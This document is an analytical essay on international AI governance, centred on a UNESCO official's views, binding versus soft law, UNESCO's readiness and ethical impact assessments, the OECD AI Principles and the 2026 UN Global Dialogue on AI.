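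In Geneva two years earlier, she had avoided the question of whether AI regulation should be risk-based. Ashutosh Chadha of Microsoft had called for risk-based AI governance, and she later said, while describing the EIA, that "we can discuss whether risk-based or not, that's a different discussion". The question matters for her position because a risk-based law places few or no requirements on most AI systems, whereas her definition of ethical AI requires every system to respect human rights. The two are compatible if other laws protect people from low-risk systems, but she has not explained how she would combine them.

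Her silence probably doesn't signal hostility. In October 2023, her Sector launched a project on AI supervision with the Commission and the Dutch regulator (Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands*, 2023). UNESCO, which can't enforce rules itself, provided analysis, training and practical tools to help authorities supervise AI in line with the Act (European Commission, *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*). Whether she took part in the project personally is not on record.

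### The case for binding law

Amanda Leal made the best case for regulation at the Geneva session. She pointed out that developers know what data they used and what choices they made, while people outside the company don't. She asked the audience whether they felt able to demand information or seek redress when an AI system produced something wrong or harmful. If they can't, she argued, developers should have to prove that their systems are fair and transparent, and somebody needs an effective way to question them.

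An applicant rejected by CV-sorting software can't inspect the training data and doesn't know how the software treated anyone else. The employer may not know either. A developer with good test results might publish them voluntarily, but one whose software discriminates has every reason not to, even though that is when people most need the results.

Chadha inadvertently supported this point. He said that a major problem in cybersecurity is that companies keep quiet about breaches because they fear the consequences, and that AI companies must not do the same. He did not say what would stop them. A legal duty to disclose, with penalties, would at least give them a reason not to keep quiet.

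Competition is another reason for binding rules. A company that pays for careful testing can lose business to one that doesn't, unless both must do it. At a later UNESCO session in Geneva in July 2025, the philosopher Mira Wolf-Bauwens described a year of interviews with colleagues in quantum computing. According to the session's machine-written report, she found that people with sincere ethical concerns compromised on them under pressure from their companies and funders. If that is also true in AI, training developers in ethics will not be enough.

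Leal did not think regulators could do everything. People use the same AI models in many countries, so she also wanted civil society and other groups involved in oversight. But she argued that their involvement had to go "hand-in-hand with regulation", partly because regulation would unlock public funding for it that nobody otherwise has an incentive to provide. Researchers at the University of Bath similarly wrote in a submission to the UN that principles like those in the Recommendation cannot by themselves resolve every regulatory concern.

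At the end of the session, Squicciarini explained unequal information in economic terms. One person has information that another lacks, and can use it to get a better bargaining position. She applied this idea to people who spread fake news and proposed raising awareness as the remedy. Awareness may help someone doubt a fake video, but it won't let a job applicant see how an employer's software works.

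The best defence of soft law came from another UNESCO official, Dafna Feinholz, who had led the drafting of the Recommendation. At the 2025 session she rejected the idea that nobody complies without a binding treaty. In her experience, non-binding texts are useful because they deal with ethical issues, which change more slowly than technologies, and because each country can adapt them. Lawmakers had to amend the AI Act within two years and its standards are still mostly unfinished, which gives her argument some support. But flexibility doesn't help the applicant if her government or the developer chooses not to act. Even in the EU, until December 2027 she will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, and on any voluntary measures the developer has taken.

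## Institutional readiness, the OECD principles and the UN talks

Institutional readiness means having the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to govern AI. A job applicant in the EU who suspects that software rejected her unfairly can at least turn to laws older than the AI Act and to the authorities that enforce them. Many countries have few such laws or authorities. If one of them copied the AI Act word for word, it might still have nobody who could test the software or hear a complaint like hers.

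At UNESCO's Geneva session in 2024, Squicciarini described the RAM as a way to help countries "take a snapshot of where they are". She listed infrastructure, legislation and the main actors, including companies and other groups as well as government.

### How the RAM works

The questionnaire in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) covers five dimensions. Some questions require figures, which assessors can often take from existing databases, and others require a judgement. If a country has a national AI strategy, for example, the assessors also ask whether the strategy has a budget and whether anyone has checked that it works. One of the opening questions is whether the government tells people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services.

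In a submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) gave examples of the gaps that assessments had found.

| Dimension | Subjects of the questions | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI law and strategy, data protection, procurement, due process | Chile: poor coordination between ministries on data |
| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environment, health, culture | Senegal: farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly elsewhere |
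| Scientific and educational | Research, AI talent, curricula, public access to training | South Africa: only 15% of people had basic computing skills |
| Economic | Labour market, investment, output | Indonesia: research and development spending of 0.2% of GDP |
| Technological and infrastructural | Connectivity, standards, computing power, statistics | Kenya: internet access of 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones |

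An assessment starts once UNESCO has political support from the government. UNESCO then helps form a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and companies, and an independent consultant or research organisation usually gathers the answers. The team discusses a draft with a wider group at a final workshop. UNESCO publishes the country report with a roadmap suggesting which institutions the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries. A government can ask for a new assessment later to track its progress.

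By November 2025 the RAM was under way in more than 70 countries, with funding from Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. It is voluntary, and the government being assessed has officials on the national team and helps design the roadmap. This involvement probably gives assessors better access to data and makes the government more willing to act on the advice. It also gives the government a chance to soften criticism of itself.

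### The assessment of India

UNESCO's South Asia office assessed India's readiness for AI with the law firm Ikigai Law and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to promote AI. They held five consultations, two in New Delhi and one each in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Guwahati. More than 200 experts attended the last one, in June 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UNESCO and MeitY Host the 5th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment* (2025), a government press release. More than 600 people took part overall.

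UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched the report on 16 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. In its account of the launch, UNESCO (2026) said that India had 16% of the world's AI talent and had filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. It also praised India's progress on multilingual AI and digital public services. These are mostly signs of a strong AI industry, and a country could have all of them while governing AI badly.

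On governance, the assessors found a mixture of general laws, sector-specific standards and voluntary guidelines. People they consulted supported the government's principle-based approach but wanted a clearer review of regulatory gaps, according to Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India's AI readiness*. One of the report's eight main recommendations is therefore a comprehensive review of risks and laws. This recommendation is a little odd, because the assessment took eighteen months and already had a legal dimension. But the review could help a rejected applicant, since it might establish whether Indian law lets her challenge an automated decision.

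The other main recommendations are:

- guidelines to help developers and users of AI apply ethical principles
- better coordination between the national and state governments
- wider access to good datasets
- public trust, through governance, procurement and awareness
- preparing workers for AI
- attention to the environment when planning AI infrastructure
- more diversity among AI workers and researchers

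Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* describes a proposed national platform that would identify jobs at risk and offer workers training and financial support. Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness* reports that smaller cities had yet to benefit fully from India's computing schemes and that the assessors wanted compulsory, routine AI training for public servants.

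Squicciarini had a small public part in this. When Das interviewed her in May 2025, while the assessment was still in progress, she welcomed India's leadership in AI ethics. At the launch, she moderated a conversation with Vilas Dhar, who runs the McGovern Foundation, which had supported the report. Her colleague Eunsong Kim presented the findings. No record has been found of what Squicciarini said at the launch, or of her working on the assessment itself.

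### Whether assessments lead to action

The ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, said at the launch that the report would help inform India's AI policy, but there is little evidence so far that assessments elsewhere have produced laws or institutions.

The clearest reported effect of the assessments is on national strategies. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* says that recommendations from Egypt's assessment went into its national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The effect on Chile's laws is less clear. According to Indice Latam, a regional AI index, Chile's assessors recommended an oversight body and laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and Chile passed both laws in 2024. The assessment may have helped the data protection law pass, but it was not the law's origin, because Congress had been considering the bill since 2017, four years before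 the Recommendation existed.

El Salvador already had a national AI agency, which worked with UNESCO on the assessment. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes the country as a regional leader on readiness indicators because of its strong legal structures, including data protection and cybersecurity laws. But in March 2022 its government declared a state of emergency, which it repeatedly extended, and suspended rights such as the right to be told the reason for an arrest. The RAM has questions on due process, so an assessor could record the suspension. Still, a country can have the right laws and agencies for AI without its government respecting human rights, which is what Squicciarini means by ethics.

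An independent review of UNESCO as a whole by MOPAN, a network of donor governments, found that it needed to track its results better (UK National Commission for UNESCO, *MOPAN publishes UNESCO assessment report 2025*). The review did not single out the RAM, but the criticism seems to apply to it. UNESCO counts assessments and publishes their findings. To know whether they work, it would also have to follow what governments did next and compare them with similar countries that had no assessment. UNESCO says it is refining the method and preparing a synthesis of completed assessments, which could be a start.

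UNDP, the UN's development agency, offers governments its own AI readiness assessment, with UNESCO's standards as the ethical part, so duplication is also a risk. A small ministry could reasonably question the need to answer two UN questionnaires on the same subject.

### Assessing one system

Although Squicciarini emphasised the EIA's use by companies, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies.

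Suppose a city wants to buy CV-sorting software for its own recruitment. Its officials would start by describing the problem and explaining why AI is a proportionate way to solve it. They would check that the system involves no social scoring or mass surveillance, decide who is responsible for what, and plan how to consult the people it affects. They would then work through the Recommendation's principles. For fairness, they would ask what safeguards against discrimination the software has and which groups of applicants it might harm. They should start before the purchase and repeat the exercise at intervals while the software is in use.

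The officials probably won't know what data the developer used. UNESCO suggests that they ask bidders such questions, take the answers into account when choosing a supplier, and write requirements into the contract. This gives a voluntary tool some force, because a company that wants the contract has to answer and the city can sue if it breaks the terms. It also helps with the problem of unequal information that Amanda Leal raised in Geneva. But a city doesn't have to use the EIA, and UNESCO only encourages it to publish the result.

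UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a Chilean university laboratory, tested the EIA in Colombia, Peru and Paraguay. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study written with AI assistance, says teams typically needed one or two sessions of about half a day. In Bogotá, the assessment raised questions about how the city's chatbot, Chatico, handled residents' data and whether anyone was overseeing it properly. Participants elsewhere wanted plainer language and a modular version they could adapt to different systems. UNESCO says it is using these suggestions to revise the tool, but there is no public account of what the institutions changed in their own systems.

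These pilots partly address Fadi Daou's complaint that almost nobody knows how to be ethical. The EIA gave teams a procedure, and some reported that it started new conversations about responsible AI, but it is unknown whether it protected anyone.

In a leaflet on the Recommendation, UNESCO says that the two tools address the impossibility of regulating every aspect of AI "without stifling innovation". UNESCO therefore accepts there that too much regulation can hold innovation back, contrary to what Squicciarini told the India panel. The leaflet's position is more defensible than hers, and it makes a better case for the tools.

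### Working with companies

Paraguay's pilot was the only one at a private company, Excelsis, which tried the EIA on a chatbot for its own data. UNESCO's business council, led by Microsoft and Telefónica, was responsible for adapting the tool for companies more generally. In Geneva, Squicciarini defended business involvement, saying that the private sector develops most of the technology, so any attempt to steer it without business "just wouldn't work". Companies also need different checks than governments do, because they design products rather than write laws.

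She made a similar argument about civil society. She said campaign groups had often complained about things that didn't work because nobody had involved them in designing the solutions. UNESCO's approach was to bring everyone in earlier.

Squicciarini is surely right that a procedure written without developers might be unusable, but the same companies would later use it on their own products, so they have an interest in making it easy to pass. The company version also loses the main strength of the public one, which is that a buyer asks the questions and can refuse to sign. If a company asks itself the questions and keeps the answers private, the EIA becomes self-regulation. Gabriela Ramos, who then ran Squicciarini's Sector, wrote in the foreword to the RAM that the Recommendation rests on the belief that self-regulation is insufficient. An outside auditor or a duty to publish the answers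 would solve much of this problem, but Squicciarini mentioned neither when she described the council's work.

An audience member raised the same difficulty more bluntly in a question about VASA-1, Microsoft's talking-video system. Having just heard that the solution was to talk to companies like Microsoft, the questioner asked how to handle "that kind of nonsense". While Ashutosh Chadha was answering for Microsoft, someone called out that the company was doing it for profit. Chadha said that bad actors would use such technology anyway. As an example of the guardrails he promised, he described an image generator that had refused to show him a woman slapping a boy.

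The questioner was mistaken about the release, but it was still fair to ask what UNESCO would do if a company on its council released something harmful. UNESCO could presumably criticise the company or end the partnership, but it has no power to stop a release.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD, where Squicciarini then worked, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, before UNESCO set its own standards for AI. It revised them in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI, expanding the text on misinformation and on people's ability to override or shut down a harmful system.

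| | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 42 in 2019; 47 by the 2024 revision, counting the EU | 193 in 2021 |
| Content | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | Four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas |
| Definition of AI | Yes; the definition in the EU AI Act closely follows it | None, by choice |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding |

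The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. The OECD also recommends that governments invest in research, support an open environment for AI, adapt their policies, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Much of this overlaps with UNESCO's text, which covers culture, gender, health and the environment in more detail.

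Squicciarini's 2022 slides have two pages headed "Lack of a global standard and benchmarks". She then writes that principles had existed for many years but that the Recommendation "goes into details of actions". She never names the OECD in the slides, so reading this as a contrast with the OECD's principles is an inference. Those principles were only three years old at the time, and she may have had older ones in mind.

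The contrast is fair as a description of the two texts. The Recommendation is much more detailed, and an entry in the OECD's own database says that the Recommendation's policy areas set out "concrete actions". Far more governments also backed it. But the gap before 2021 was smaller than the slides imply. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and India, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so the main AI powers had already agreed on a short common text.

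The OECD calls its five principles "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". They ask developers and users of AI to respect human rights and to seek good outcomes for people and the planet, which is close to what Squicciarini calls ethical. Her objection that "responsible" can mean as little as obeying local law, as in her T-shirt example, therefore doesn't apply to the OECD's text, and no record has been found of her saying that it does.

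UNESCO uses the OECD's work in its own tools. The RAM refers assessors to the OECD's database of AI policies, and the EIA uses the OECD's system for classifying AI. The two organisations' texts are better used together than treated as rivals, particularly by a government that wants a usable definition of AI from the OECD and detailed policy advice from UNESCO.

### The UN talks and the American withdrawal

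In her 2025 interview with Das, Squicciarini said of UNESCO's work with countries that "we don't view it as a struggle". She described a two-way dialogue that helps UNESCO see what works and where countries need more support. The RAM is the obvious example of this dialogue. The wider UN negotiations have taken a similar form, although she was not talking about them.

In Geneva a year earlier, she had said that UNESCO had partnered with Brazil, which held the G20 presidency in 2024, on how to use AI to reduce inequality and avoid creating more. She took this as a sign that the issue had reached the highest level of decision-making.

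The UN's process began with the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The compact led to a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, the panel warned in its first report that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI. The panel did not recommend any policies and left those decisions to governments.

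More than 170 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-generated transcript of the opening. They were not negotiating a treaty. Estonia's ambassador, who co-chaired the Dialogue, said the aim was to understand differences better and find areas of agreement, not to eliminate the differences.

Several speakers supported the case for readiness. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the scientific panel, told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He planned to propose a global fund for skills, data and computing power. A poor country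 can use the RAM to learn what it lacks, but without such funding it may not be able to act on its roadmap.

UNESCO coordinated the Dialogue's secretariat with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, told delegates that it was working with more than 80 countries, that more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff had benefited from its training and tools, and that it was considering a new global instrument to protect children and young people. The UN's own digital technology office is taking over the temporary coordinating role for the next session, planned for New York in May 2027.

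El-Enany still thinks UNESCO can be a "moderator" of the global debate, he told the news agency AFP in an interview published by Noovo Info as *L'UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l'IA* (2026). This role is close to Squicciarini's description of dialogue and suits an organisation that cannot enforce anything, but it works less well with a government that doesn't want to take part. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

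The United States is also leaving UNESCO, effective 31 December 2026. The Trump administration announced the decision in July 2025, accusing the organisation of anti-Israel bias and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. No comment by Squicciarini on the decision has been found.

This weakens UNESCO's claim to have set a global standard, though the standard was never fully global. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, so it was not among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. Its absence matters more than most because, according to Squicciarini's slides, AI is "in the hands of few" and most AI patents go to groups in the United States and China. China adopted UNESCO's text and the United States adopted the OECD's, but neither country adopted both.

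The Recommendation can still influence American companies through other countries' laws and purchasing rules, and Microsoft can work with UNESCO whether or not the United States is a member. But from January, the United States will no longer even have to report to UNESCO on what it does with the organisation's recommendations.
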